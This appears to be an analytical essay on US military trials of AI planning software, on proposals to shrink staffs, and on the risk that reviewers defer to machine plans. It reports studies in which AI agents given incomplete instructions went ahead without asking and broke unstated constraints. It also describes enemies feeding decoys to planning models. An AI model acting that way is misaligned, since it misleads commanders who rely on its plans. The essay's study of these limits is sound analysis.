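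A mistake like that is hard to see. The weapon exists, is in range and can destroy the target, and the plan would be a good one on a clear day. To reject it, an officer has to know what kind of sensor the weapon carries and what the weather is, and consider the two together. Looking up the plan's facts would not reveal the mistake, as it would with the brigade's invented checkpoints, because the infrared plan states nothing false and the fault is that it doesn't consider how the weather affects the sensor.

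The release's claim and the general's can both be true, because people write flawed plans too. Neither source gives an overall error rate for people or machines. The closest figure is Ohlund's statement that a single correction would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90. If people and software both got 70 per cent right, an officer would have about one bad plan to find among three written by people, but about 1,800 among 6,000 written by software.

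### Two hundred hours of checking

Claude expects to need a person to check the plans "for the foreseeable future". If an officer could check one in two minutes, which is quick for someone who must compare a weapon, a target, a forecast and a route, the 6,000 solutions that one company's software produced in an hour would take 200 hours to check. Finishing in one hour would take 200 officers. At 30 seconds a plan, the checking would still take 50 hours of work.

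Claude's smaller example has the same problem. Checking ten plans at two minutes each takes 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes people needed to write three. The software is 400 times faster per plan before checking, but less than three times faster once its plans are checked, or less than four times faster if the people's plans are checked too. Making the software faster would barely change this, because checking takes nearly all the time.

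Nobody would read all 6,000. The software ranks its solutions, so an officer could check the top three for each of the 20 problems in two hours, or only the top one in 40 minutes. Either way, 297 or 299 of every 300 options are ruled out by the ranking before anyone looks at them. DefenseScoop reports that the rankings followed the commander's intent and the changing situation, so somebody had turned that intent into a form a program could apply. An officer who reads only three plans relies on that translation to rule out the rest. The top three may also share a flaw, since a program that ignores cloud could rank three infrared weapons highest.

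Software errors repeat, which makes them easier to find and fix. A tired officer may forget the weather in one plan and remember it in the next, but a program with no rule about cloud makes the same mistake every time cloud matters. Ohlund's single correction, if it worked as he said, would have fixed a fifth of one company's output at once. Testers could therefore check a sample, look for types of error and add rules to catch them. They should do this in the months before a war, when nobody is waiting for the answer, and Claude agreed that a system for real use would need much longer than a two-week sprint. Testing won't find errors that arise from situations the testers didn't think of.

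### DASH-3 and the 97 per cent

In September the Air Force moved on to actual courses of action. Six companies and the squadron's team took part, with battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain. The participants had an hour to plan. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists some of the problems. A few were ordinary for an air force, such as planning an airstrike or finding somewhere to land when bombs have damaged the home base. Others were stranger, such as investigating an odd electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy vessel that was drifting.

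People typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and the Air Force judged 48 per cent of their options "viable and tactically valid". The best tool took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of its options met that standard. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant outputs that language models can produce.

The figure of 48 per cent also suggests that the DASH-2 result may be less impressive than it looks. The tasks were different, so the figure doesn't apply directly to DASH-2. But if battle managers get about half their plans wrong when they work with unfamiliar weapons, matching their accuracy is not a demanding test for software.

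Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview with Breaking Defense. The organisers deliberately took the participants outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space, cyber and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also put the participants under stress, which did not affect the software, because they wanted a realistic battle with people demanding a plan immediately.

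The data were also unfamiliar. Battle managers normally use secret networks that hold weapons' actual performance data. Getting permission to run new software there can take months, so the experiment used unclassified approximations. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets listing the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, but Ohlund said that "the computer does not forget."

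Some of the gap between 48 and 97 may therefore reflect differences in memory. An officer with sound tactical sense might still send the wrong jammer because he confused two rows of a spreadsheet, and a searchable table might prevent that mistake. The Air Force reported no results for battle managers with such a table, so it is hard to say how much of the software's advantage came from its planning and how much from ready access to the figures, which a much simpler program could provide.

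The winning company had also done a lot of work in advance. Ohlund said it "had normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing into a form its program could use. The recorded time of less than a minute did not include this preparation. In a war, the briefing changes whenever the enemy moves, a ship breaks down or the general changes his mind, and somebody has to prepare it again. That job is partly clerical, but translating a paragraph of commander's intent for a program also requires deciding what the commander meant.

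The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent appears to describe people in general. Henley gives no scores for the other tools or for the best human team. The winner among seven teams will look better than a typical entrant, partly by merit and partly by luck. Henley also does not say how many plans the percentages are based on, who graded the plans, or whether the graders knew which ones came from a machine.

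These limits are serious, but the result is still useful because many crews in a big war would be junior, harassed and short of knowledge about other services' weapons. If the Air Force asked its present battle managers to plan across every service, it might get about 48 per cent. The experiment gives decent support for giving such a crew a planning tool with clean data, but almost none for the idea that software plans better than a staff that includes a naval officer, a cyber specialist and people who have used the weapons before. Ohlund did not claim that it does, and said that none of the tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners on its own.

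Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who began as a sceptic, described the division of labour more modestly than the headline figures suggest. She told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, so a plan can evidently pass as viable and still need work. Nguyen also said that these outputs increased her trust in the system, which is welcome if the remaining flaws are easy to see, but less so if they resemble the infrared weapon.

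### Joining the steps together in 2026

Generating courses of action is one of the 13 steps, and each step feeds the next. In May 2026 the Air Force tested software that did three of the steps in a row. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the experiment, called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. One company's program recommended actions against a target, a second company's program ranked capabilities for each action, and a third built a course of action around each pairing of action and capability. An Air Force laboratory wrote the software that passed data between the three programs.

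Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool the team completed five or six in that time. His estimate covers the team's whole job, so it is a better indication of the practical benefit than a count of plans per second, but it is still one officer's impression after a week of practice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported in July that the data analysis was continuing. Ohlund spoke of significantly faster decisions but gave no figures for accuracy.

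Accuracy matters more when steps are chained. If each step is right 97 per cent of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, three steps are all right 91 per cent of the time and thirteen only 67 per cent. Real errors don't fit these assumptions exactly. A later program might reject an impossible pairing, or it might produce a good refuelling plan for an aircraft that should not be flying. Chaining also multiplies the options. Five possible actions with ten capabilities for each make 50 courses of action for a single target, and an officer who spends two minutes checking each one needs an hour and 40 minutes.

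The Air Force could place a person between the steps, which would take time but stop a mistake before other software built on it. This is possible because the work is divided into steps, and it may be the best argument for using the Transformational Model to allocate tasks. A commander could insist on seeing the list of desirable actions, then let the programs run unattended from weapon to tanker. Ohlund, however, put the commander at the end of the process. He said that a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack, so the computers should do the staff work and present "the highest quality menu of decisions" to the commander who does.

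### What "viable" measures

Every option on that menu would have passed some test of viability, so the contents of the test matter. The Air Force has not published a full definition with its DASH-3 results, but Ohlund says the tools considered risk, fuel, time, routes and force packaging, which means putting together the right mix of aircraft and support. Most of these are suitable for a machine to check. For example, working out whether a bomber can reach the target and return with one refuelling is arithmetic that tired people get wrong, and a plan that fails on fuel cannot be flown.

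Weather was largely missing from the experiment because the simulation could not represent it fully. The organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by telling the participants that an airfield had closed. Claude's example of what went wrong in DASH-2 was the infrared weapon in the clouds, and the experiment that produced the 97 per cent figure did not fully test for that kind of error.

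Viability is also a pass-or-fail measure, so a clever plan scores no higher than a dull one. A company that wanted a high score could propose only cautious plans with spare fuel and extra escorts. Each would pass, but the Air Force might not have enough tankers to fly them all on the same day. Unless the software tracks which tankers it has already assigned, two viable plans may also rely on the same tanker at the same hour. And a viable strike may hit a target that was not worth attacking.

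The enemy's reaction is also absent from Ohlund's list, unless some of it comes under risk. The briefing gave each weapon a fixed probability of defeating its target, which holds only if the target behaves as expected. The plan against the radar by the harbour might have enough fuel, a jammer, four escorts and a missile with an 80 per cent chance of a hit, but the radar's crew could detect the jamming, switch the radar off and drive it into a warehouse. If the same program plans the next six strikes and uses the same efficient corridor each time, the enemy can move its missiles under that corridor. Army staffs look for such reactions when they wargame.

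The Air Force has begun to set problems of this sort. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another DASH, held in July 2026, in which the rules of engagement changed while the participants were working. Ohlund said this one focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what an opponent chooses, and later ones would continue with it. The participants had to weigh trade-offs in problems with "no perfect answer". Henley reports no viability score for that experiment. To score a plan, graders would first have to decide how the enemy would respond to it, and two experienced officers could disagree about that and grade the same plan differently.

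## The proposal for a smaller headquarters built around machine analysis

In October 2026, an essay in War on the Rocks used the Las Vegas results to argue for redesigning military staffs. It acknowledged some limits of those results but still argued that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while largely preserving the part that coordinates this information and is accountable for it.

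People wanted smaller staffs before the October essay appeared. In a 2025 Defense One article, a scholar and Army reserve officer argues that headquarters have grown so much, as war spread to air, space and information, that extra staff now add little except coordination problems. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, adds that large central staffs are vulnerable to Chinese cyber attacks, jamming and long-range strikes. The October essay offers a rule for deciding which posts to cut.

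### Why the running estimate comes first

The essay starts with the running estimate because it treats this as the basic unit of staff work. Keeping an estimate current means collecting reports, comparing them and revising the result, which software does quickly and without lapses from boredom. The essay also argues that staffs do this work badly. It cites an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need to decide, because their staffs present raw data instead of conclusions.

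Every new speciality, such as cyber or space, brings another estimate that the staff has to reconcile with all the others. Six estimates make 15 pairs that might disagree, and eight make 28. If one system could keep the estimates consistent, the staff would need fewer people to carry information between sections.

The proposal would first cut the posts of people who collect data and assemble briefings. It would also shrink intelligence synthesis and course-of-action development, though the essay acknowledges that both require interpretation. Officers in those jobs would question the analysis instead of building it. The commander would still make decisions about risk. The essay warns against cutting a job for each task that is automated, and argues that the cuts should fall most lightly on people with enough experience to challenge the machine.

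Separating the people who produce information from those who challenge it is harder than this rule suggests. Suppose the supply section of the brigade attacking the bridge adds up its battalions' fuel reports and finds enough for 60 kilometres. A sergeant who spent the morning on the radio knows that one battalion's figure is nine hours old and that its vehicles have been moving ever since. His formal job is only to collect data, but he is the one person in the section who can say that the total is wrong. Software could flag the old report if someone had programmed it to check the time, but it would not account for the battalion supply officer's habit of always rounding up.

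The main military benefit would be concealment. A smaller staff needs less equipment and gives off fewer radio signals, so it can split into several sites and move before drones or long-range weapons find it. Army planners are already redesigning command posts in this way, using lessons from Ukraine. But officers at separate sites have to transmit what they used to say across a table, and a model running on a distant server needs its own link. The reduction in signals therefore depends on where the software runs as well as how many people the army removes.

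### Agent Network and GenAI.mil

The essay cites two Pentagon systems as evidence that machines have begun to do this work. The first is Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026. An AI agent is software that takes a series of steps towards a goal instead of answering one question at a time. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders structured options within seconds, while people still make the decisions about targets. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the Pentagon's AI office runs the project with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, and will start with military decision-making and predictive targeting.

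The head of that office, Cameron Stanley, called it "warfighting AI at operational scale". But the same announcement listed testing and operational evaluation as future steps, so it is evidence of what the Pentagon wants the system to do. Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged in August that the AI the US military uses is mostly narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

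The second system, GenAI.mil, is a website where military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial chatbots. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In August, the Pentagon added Grok and a military version of ChatGPT, the latter for unclassified documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

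Use of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, appears to have grown very quickly. It had 80,000 users in December and 1.5 million in June (Constantin, 2026). In September, more than 2 million people used it in one week (Graham, 2026), up to two-thirds of the more than 3 million people for whom the Pentagon built it. About half a million count as "power users" (Harper, 2026).

These numbers are weak evidence about staff work. According to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, the Pentagon mandated use of the site, so a person who logs in once to satisfy a superior may count as a user. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, which is hard to reconcile with earlier Pentagon figures. The Ukrainian news report *Пентагон уклав угоди з техгігантами, щоб інтегрувати ШІ у засекречені військові мережі* (bzh.life) gives those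 figures as 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in five months. Even 99 million prompts would average only about 76 per user, or three or four a week.

GenAI.mil also handles nothing above sensitive unclassified data, and a wartime estimate of the enemy would be secret. The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks, but a staff can't assume a tool it knows from GenAI.mil will be available there.

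A better example of a machine doing the work of a running estimate comes from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands. During the 2026 war with Iran, its programmers built a tool that summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds. Four or five people had previously spent hours on the same job. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) notes that the claim comes from one official's interview with DefenseScoop and that nobody has verified it independently. The official also said that about half of the 33 tools built in the first two weeks were still in use. A headquarters that had abolished a post for each tool during those two weeks would have been trying to refill about half of those posts by the autumn.

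### Two other ways of dividing the work

*Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) divides staff work by stage rather than by post. It covers action officers, the people who draft papers and gather approvals in national security agencies. Samuel Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon and an Army reservist, illustrates the five stages with a task he was once given, a plan to merge several streams of reports into a new decision tool.

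| Stage | What Canter would automate | What he would leave to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement: somebody sets a task | Starting predictable or legally required tasks; asking executives to fill gaps in their guidance | Ownership of the task |
| Assignment: an office receives it | Matching the task to an office by using organisation charts and regulations | Tasks that fit no office |
| Analysis: an officer works out the problem | Breaking a framed problem into parts; attacking the plan as a devil's advocate | The first framing of the problem |
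| Deliverable: the officer writes a paper or briefing | Drafting and tailoring the product | Knowing what the organisation will fund and accept |
| Implementation: others carry it out | Collecting updates and writing status reports | Setting priorities and pressing people to finish |

Canter's task failed at every stage. An official signed it days before leaving office, several offices passed it around until it was weeks overdue, and the result needed technical infrastructure that did not exist. Canter thinks that software would have sent the task to the right desk sooner and improved the analysis, but that it could also have made a bad idea look more legitimate.

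His ranking of the stages conflicts with the October essay on both coordination and analysis. Canter is most confident about automating assignment, which is coordination, while the essay proposes keeping the coordinators. He considers analysis the riskiest stage to automate, but the essay proposes having fewer people do it. Part of the difference comes from the setting. In a ministry, a chart shows which office deals with a subject, and it will still be accurate next week. In a headquarters under attack, the officer responsible for a road may be dead, and somebody has to notice and find a replacement. Canter seems to have the stronger case on analysis, because an officer who has framed a problem before consulting the machine has something to compare its answer with.

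Nichols (2026) argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the Pentagon should organise AI agents as subordinates under human commanders instead of treating AI as a tool. He wants it to qualify the agents on real missions, run them on models that units control, and hold people responsible for the risk. He has tried this at home with six graphics cards and a stack of Mac minis, using dozens of agents that look for underpriced AI hardware and follow his intent when he is away. A bad decision presumably costs him some money, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that write plans for a brigade.

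His account of responsibility is more useful. Like the brigade's captains, he holds that a machine can't be answerable for its work, so all the risk remains with the commander. This is awkward for a smaller headquarters, because if agents replace ten sections, the commander can no longer hold a section chief to account for each estimate. The commander answers personally for all ten and has fewer people to help check them.

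Some commands are adding AI agents without proposing to cut staff. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command and sees agents as a way to strengthen his workforce rather than replace it. His staff decide task by task whether an agent may work alone, and for now a person checks everything. This costs more than the October proposal because the command pays for both people and software, but if it later decides to rely less on agents, it won't have to find experienced officers again.

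### Whether the remaining officers would catch the errors

The smaller staff works only if its officers notice when the machine is wrong. The October essay acknowledges that quickly reviewing a polished recommendation is a different mental task from building one. It cites Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita of CSET, who found that keeping a "human in the loop" gives little protection when a system's design encourages users to defer to it.

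CSET's Patriot and Aegis cases concern missile defence, where this problem has occurred before. In 2003, Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot crews had seconds to decide, while planners reading an estimate may have hours, so they have a better chance of catching a mistake. But a missile crew sees the result at once, whereas a planner who accepts a wrong fuel figure may not find out for two days, by which time other plans depend on it.

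An incident at the US Army War College comes closer to staff work. Wilcox and Metcalf watched a game there on 18 July 2025, during a course for staff officers from the Army's regional headquarters. One team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using AI because of what they had seen in earlier games. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked the machine for a solution. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players noticed this only 30 minutes into the game. One of them still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

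The players found the mistake only after they had started to carry out the plan, when mistakes are hardest to correct. In an exercise on a Chinese cyber attack earlier that month, student strategists left Taiwan out of their policy proposals, and the AI never mentioned it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't infer a consideration that nothing in the material suggests. One exercise is weak evidence for a claim about what models can ever do, particularly since the students missed Taiwan too. The exercise's lead facilitator did notice the omission, which supports the essay's plan to keep experienced people, provided they look for what is missing as well as check what is there.

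Wilcox and Metcalf call both cases anecdotal. Neither game had a comparison group, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Wilcox and Metcalf also report that in War College experiments, language models were unreliable at calculation, geography and long-term memory, all of which a running estimate needs. They conclude that agents aren't yet a sufficient basis for reorganising staffs. Newer models have improved. Nichols describes one that, in all six attempts, solved a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours. The same model twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older could do, so an officer can't easily guess where a system like that will go wrong.

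*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these were demonstrably incorrect. It is unclear whether the range covers all recommendations or only the incorrect ones. If it covers all of them and most were correct, the figure is little cause for concern. If it covers only the incorrect ones, a reviewer would let through six to eight of every ten errors. A second reviewer working independently would reduce that to about four to six, but a smaller staff might not have one.

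The October essay proposes that the Pentagon choose one headquarters as a testbed for alternative staff designs, which could produce better evidence. The organisers could plant known errors in the machine's estimates and count how many a full staff and a reduced staff each find. The brigade at Fort Polk caught errors too, but nobody knew how many it had missed. A pilot is also a sensible answer to the complaint, in another War on the Rocks article, that the Pentagon usually overcorrects when it designs its forces around one technology. Restoring one headquarters to its old size would be far easier than restoring all of them.

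### Lost skill, thin staffs and decoys

The essay warns that a staff that always plans with machines may be unable to plan when the network fails. A slower version of this problem affects the experienced officers it proposes to keep. A colonel who spent years as a captain and a major working out fuel for similar plans can see within ten minutes that a plan's fuel won't last. If the army removes the posts in which captains learn this, the first smaller headquarters will work well with the colonels it inherits, but fifteen years later their replacements will lack this experience.

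Brittain-Hale and Soldaat make a similar argument using Clausewitz's term *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters in it. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, thought this ability grew through experience and practice. They want military academies to make officers write out the reasoning behind their decisions and practise challenging plans, and they want headquarters to keep a way of working without the software. The brigade's captains also advise staffs to rehearse without their tools.

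Drills would probably preserve the ability to produce a basic plan by hand, but it is less clear that they can replace years of doing the work for a commander who will be angry if it is wrong. An army could keep some junior posts mainly for training and let captains write an estimate before they see the machine's version. That seems the best reply to the objection, but it means paying for work the army doesn't strictly need, and those posts would be an obvious target in the next round of cuts.

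The essay acknowledges that a small staff also has fewer spare people. Suppose three officers in a section can each brief the commander on the enemy, and each has a one in ten chance of being dead, ill or out of contact on a given day. If these chances are independent, all three will be missing one day in a thousand. With only one such officer, the commander has nobody to give the briefing one day in ten. Advocates of smaller headquarters can reply that the chances aren't independent when all three sit in the same tent, because one missile can kill them together. This is a good argument for spreading the officers out, but not for having fewer of them. An army that wants both spare officers and dispersion could place three officers at three sites and accept a smaller saving.

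Software is a weak substitute for the missing officers in one respect, because a severed link can stop it for every section at once, while people rarely all fail at the same moment. Models that units control, which Nichols prefers, would help as long as a small command post can power and protect the computers.

The enemy can also leave the software running and feed it false information. The essay describes an adversary who sets out decoy formations and sends false signals, which a headquarters with too few analysts then processes very efficiently without noticing the deception. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add that when many headquarters use the same kind of model, they lose the differences of opinion that might have helped someone recognise the trick.

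People are also easy to deceive. In 1944, German staffs believed in an Allied army group in south-east England that did not exist. A machine that compares thousands of reports might even detect that the tanks in a field never move or use fuel. But an enemy who obtains a similar model can test decoys against it repeatedly, and a decoy that fools one headquarters will then probably fool the others.

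According to the essay, China's armed forces are especially exposed to such deception. It says their procurement documents describe AI decision support partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps, and calls this a bet that the United States should not copy. The essay quotes none of these documents, so the claim needs some caution. Procurement documents can show what an army wanted to buy and perhaps how an official justified the expense, but not that the system works or that officers obey it. Even if the claim is right, whether China's forces are especially exposed depends on how they use the software, since a weak officer with a good warning system may be harder to fool than one without it.

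Any country's headquarters could protect itself by giving two or three analysts the original reports and having them describe the enemy before they see the machine's account. Where the two accounts differ, the commander could send a drone or a patrol to look. Those analysts would spend their day collecting and comparing reports, so their posts would be among the first cut under the October proposal.

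## Planners at US Forces Japan put an ill-defined question to language models

The brigade staff at Fort Polk asked its AI tools to list the tasks contained in an order, and the battle managers in Las Vegas asked theirs for ways to strike a target. An officer could check those answers with some effort. Planners at US Forces Japan, the American military headquarters in that country, asked language models what their own headquarters was for, which is a harder question. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026), by a Marine Corps officer in the headquarters' strategic plans branch, describes what happened.

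The planners were working on a campaign plan for the command's transformation. A campaign plan links many operations and activities, often over years, to one strategic aim. Planners at this level repeatedly weigh one effort against another. Hochfellner (2026) explains in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* that reinforcing one effort may bring a local success but exhaust the force elsewhere, while waiting saves strength but gives up the initiative.

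Denzel's team used the models in its ordinary work to summarise material, draft text and try different ways of describing the problem. The team worked mostly on classified networks, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet inside the Maven Smart System, which the US military also uses for targeting. The planners also experimented with Ask Sage, a service that offers models from several companies, including OpenAI.

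### A headquarters with several jobs

The models had to define the command's roles, missions and functions. *Evolution of Department of Defense Directive 5100.01* (Eilon, Lyon and colleagues, 2020) lists a separate official definition for each term. A role is a broad, lasting purpose for which the law established an armed service or Special Operations Command. A mission is a task together with its purpose. A function is the "broad, general, and enduring role" for which an organisation is designed, equipped and trained. The definition of a function contains the word "role", and the definition of a role doesn't cover a regional headquarters such as US Forces Japan, so planners had to stretch the terms' meanings before they could start.

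U.S. Forces Japan's own descriptions of its mission also differ. *About USFJ* gives the mission as strengthening the alliance with Japan to deter threats and, if necessary, defeat them. On a separate page of guidance from its commander, it instead "manages" the alliance and sets conditions for the Army, Navy, Air Force and other US units in the country to be ready. The guidance lists four areas of work: operations, alliance management, policy and plans, and the bases and legal agreements that let American forces stay in Japan. In peacetime the commander represents the US Pacific commander to the American ambassador and the Japanese government, but must be ready to take operational control of forces in a crisis and carry out the plans for Japan's defence.

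The balance between these jobs was also changing. In July 2024 a senior official told Defense One that the headquarters was "primarily, an administrative command" that handled the alliance's day-to-day management but didn't command operations. Washington was about to announce plans to turn it into a joint force headquarters with more responsibility for fighting. A year later its commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Jost, wrote in U.S. Forces Japan's *Advancing the Alliance* (2025) that it would "in time" integrate operations ranging from disaster relief to armed conflict. A spokesperson quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Splits Combined US Forces Japan Forces and 5th Air Force* called the result a "warfighting headquarters". A planner who asked for the command's mission could have meant its old mission, its future one or the work it was doing at the time.

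People can agree on all these facts and still disagree about which job matters most, so more research on the command would not have settled the matter. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called such policy problems "wicked" and argued that nobody can describe them definitively, and that it makes no sense to speak of "optimal solutions" to them without first imposing severe qualifications. Crabb (2022), in *Toward Military Design*, applies the idea to military staffs and includes reorganising a joint command among his examples of wicked problems.

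### Framings that broke in different places

The models produced a series of framings. In each, they sorted the command's tasks, grouped its objectives and gave a plausible reason for the grouping. According to Denzel, each framing failed in a different place, usually because it ranked one role above another that the command could not treat as secondary.

He doesn't reproduce the framings, but it is easy to imagine how two might fail. If one treats the command as a warfighting headquarters, its dealings with Japanese ministries become support for the war plan. That describes a negotiation over a base poorly, because the two governments may care more about local residents than about any war plan. If another treats the command as the manager of an alliance, the negotiation fits well, but preparing to command troops seems secondary.

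The planners recommended that the commander accept three roles, each with its own missions and functions, and set priorities separately within each. They recommended this instead of choosing the least bad framing. According to Denzel, separate roles make sense because the command works at the policy, strategic and tactical levels at once, and each level has its own logic. On this view, the headquarters exists to coordinate responsibilities that nobody can merge into a single hierarchy.

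The failures were therefore useful, and Denzel recommends asking a model for several internally coherent framings and having planners look for where each one fails. A staff could take the list of the command's actual duties, try to place each one in every framing, and note which duties each framing demotes or drops. If the alliance framing demotes war planning and the warfighting framing demotes the negotiations, the commander has to say how those two relate. The staff then briefs the commander on that choice as well as on a recommended plan.

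Staffs could always have written several framings by hand, but rewriting an entire campaign framework took so much work that they had good reason to commit to one early. With language models, a second or third framing takes little work. Denzel also sees a drawback, because the slow work used to force planners to dwell on difficult issues, and a staff can now brief a tidy plan before anyone has thought hard about it.

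Denzel argues elsewhere in the essay that campaigns succeed through "deliberate imbalance", in which a commander favours some objectives at the expense of others. The recommended three roles with separate priorities avoid false unity, but they also put off the choice between the roles. If a missile crisis and a dispute over a base need the same officers on the same morning, somebody still has to decide which comes first. It is also unclear how much the models contributed. The command's published guidance already lists four areas of work, so an experienced planner might have reached a similar answer without AI. The broken framings may have been most useful for showing people who still hoped for a single framing that none held up.

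### How the wording shapes the answer

The question "What is the command's mission?" can go wrong in several ways, first because its wording assumes that the command has a single mission. A model will usually answer on that assumption and try to produce a sentence broad enough to cover everything the command does. The broader the sentence, the less it helps an officer who has to choose between two tasks.

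In 2006 the Pentagon added a method called operational design to its joint planning manual, to help staffs understand a problem before they plan in detail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Planner's Handbook* connects such methods with "ill-defined problems", which is what the planners in Japan had. The method's 13 standard elements serve as headings for the answer. They include objectives, decisive points and the centre of gravity, meaning the main source of an enemy's strength. Crabb objects that looking for a centre of gravity assumes an armed enemy is the main obstacle, and that the method is too closely tied to military operations when staffs often have to solve other kinds of problems. The rules on how Japanese courts may treat American soldiers have no enemy centre of gravity. A model told to use the standard headings will still write something under each of them, and Denzel warns that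 a commander may never learn that the problem didn't fit.

The model also fills in whatever the question leaves out. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, using AI agents that search for documents and write long research reports. They made complete questions less specific by removing details such as the place or period, replacing technical terms with vague ones, or cutting the user's preferences for the answer. The resulting reports met the original need less well, but their citations supported the claims about as well as before. The agents often failed to detect that anything was missing. Even when they did, they often went ahead without asking, and their searches drew more on what they had learned in training and less on the user's words.

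These were research questions, not military plans, but the result matters for anyone who checks a plan by checking its sources. A model can cite only sound sources and still answer a slightly different question from the one it was asked. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports a starker example. When the instructions left out a constraint, agents finished about as many tasks as with full instructions, but they broke the missing constraint in every task they finished. If a commander never mentions that the alliance must avoid a public quarrel this year, the model may produce a complete, well-argued plan that would cause one.

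Finally, the answer can look balanced because nobody has chosen which objectives matter most. Denzel says that AI tends to produce evenly weighted objectives and long task lists, which feel fair and are easy to defend. They also protect the people who approve them, because if six objectives are weighted equally and one fails, no one has to admit having ranked it last.

An invented example shows how much the wording can matter. Suppose a headquarters in an allied country has 30 planners and three jobs to finish by June. Negotiating the move of an airfield needs 14 planners, writing a war plan needs 18, and running an exercise with the host country's army needs 8, for a total of 40.

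One officer asks a model, "What is our mission, and which lines of effort support it?" This wording is likely to produce a mission statement about deterring aggression alongside an ally, followed by three lines of effort, one for each job. Nobody at the briefing objects, because the plan includes everyone's work. If the staff then divides its people equally, the negotiation gets 10 of the 14 planners it needs, the war plan gets 10 of 18, and the exercise gets two more than it needs.

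Another officer gives the model the same documents and asks, "Which of these jobs can't we finish together by June, and what must the commander decide?" This question prompts the model to add up the staff each job needs. The negotiation and the war plan together need 32 planners, so even cancelling the exercise would not free enough people. The commander must delay one of the two, find more planners or accept less detailed work. The answer doesn't settle which, but it makes clear to everyone at the briefing that the plan doesn't cover everything.

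The second wording has its own assumptions. One is that planners are the scarce resource, but the real limit might be the host government's patience. Another is that the jobs are separate, but the war plan may depend on the new airfield. An officer who relied on this wording alone would miss both points, which is a reason to try several wordings even when the first one works well.

### Similar plans and unspoken questions

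People who follow templates have the same trouble without AI. In *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), who both teach at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College, describe what they call a checklist effect in planning classes. Student teams that worked through the standard procedure often settled quickly on similar analyses of the enemy's centre of gravity and similar courses of action. Their plans looked sound and followed the rules. When the teachers pushed teams to ask other questions, such as what sustains the enemy's system, how its leaders understand risk, or what enables it to keep fighting, their understanding of the problem often changed. In several exercises, the teams that spent longer on the problem reached markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve.

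Sookermany and Slensvik give no numbers and don't say that the new conclusions were better. Similar answers can also mean that every team was correct. Still, the classes suggest that agreement between teams is weak evidence when they all started from the same template.

Denzel's method depends on framings that fail in different places. Sookermany and Slensvik distinguish several traditions of operational thinking. Anglo-American planners use analysis to find the enemy's centre of gravity. In a German tradition, planners rely on the commander to recognise the decisive place as the fight develops. Soviet planners sought to put pressure on the enemy's whole system over time. Sookermany and Slensvik expect AI to amplify whichever tradition planners already follow, and they think current tools suit the Anglo-American one best. A model could therefore produce ten framings that have different headings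 but share an assumption, and comparing them would not expose it. A staff could reduce this risk by asking for framings from different traditions, or by having an officer write one without the model.

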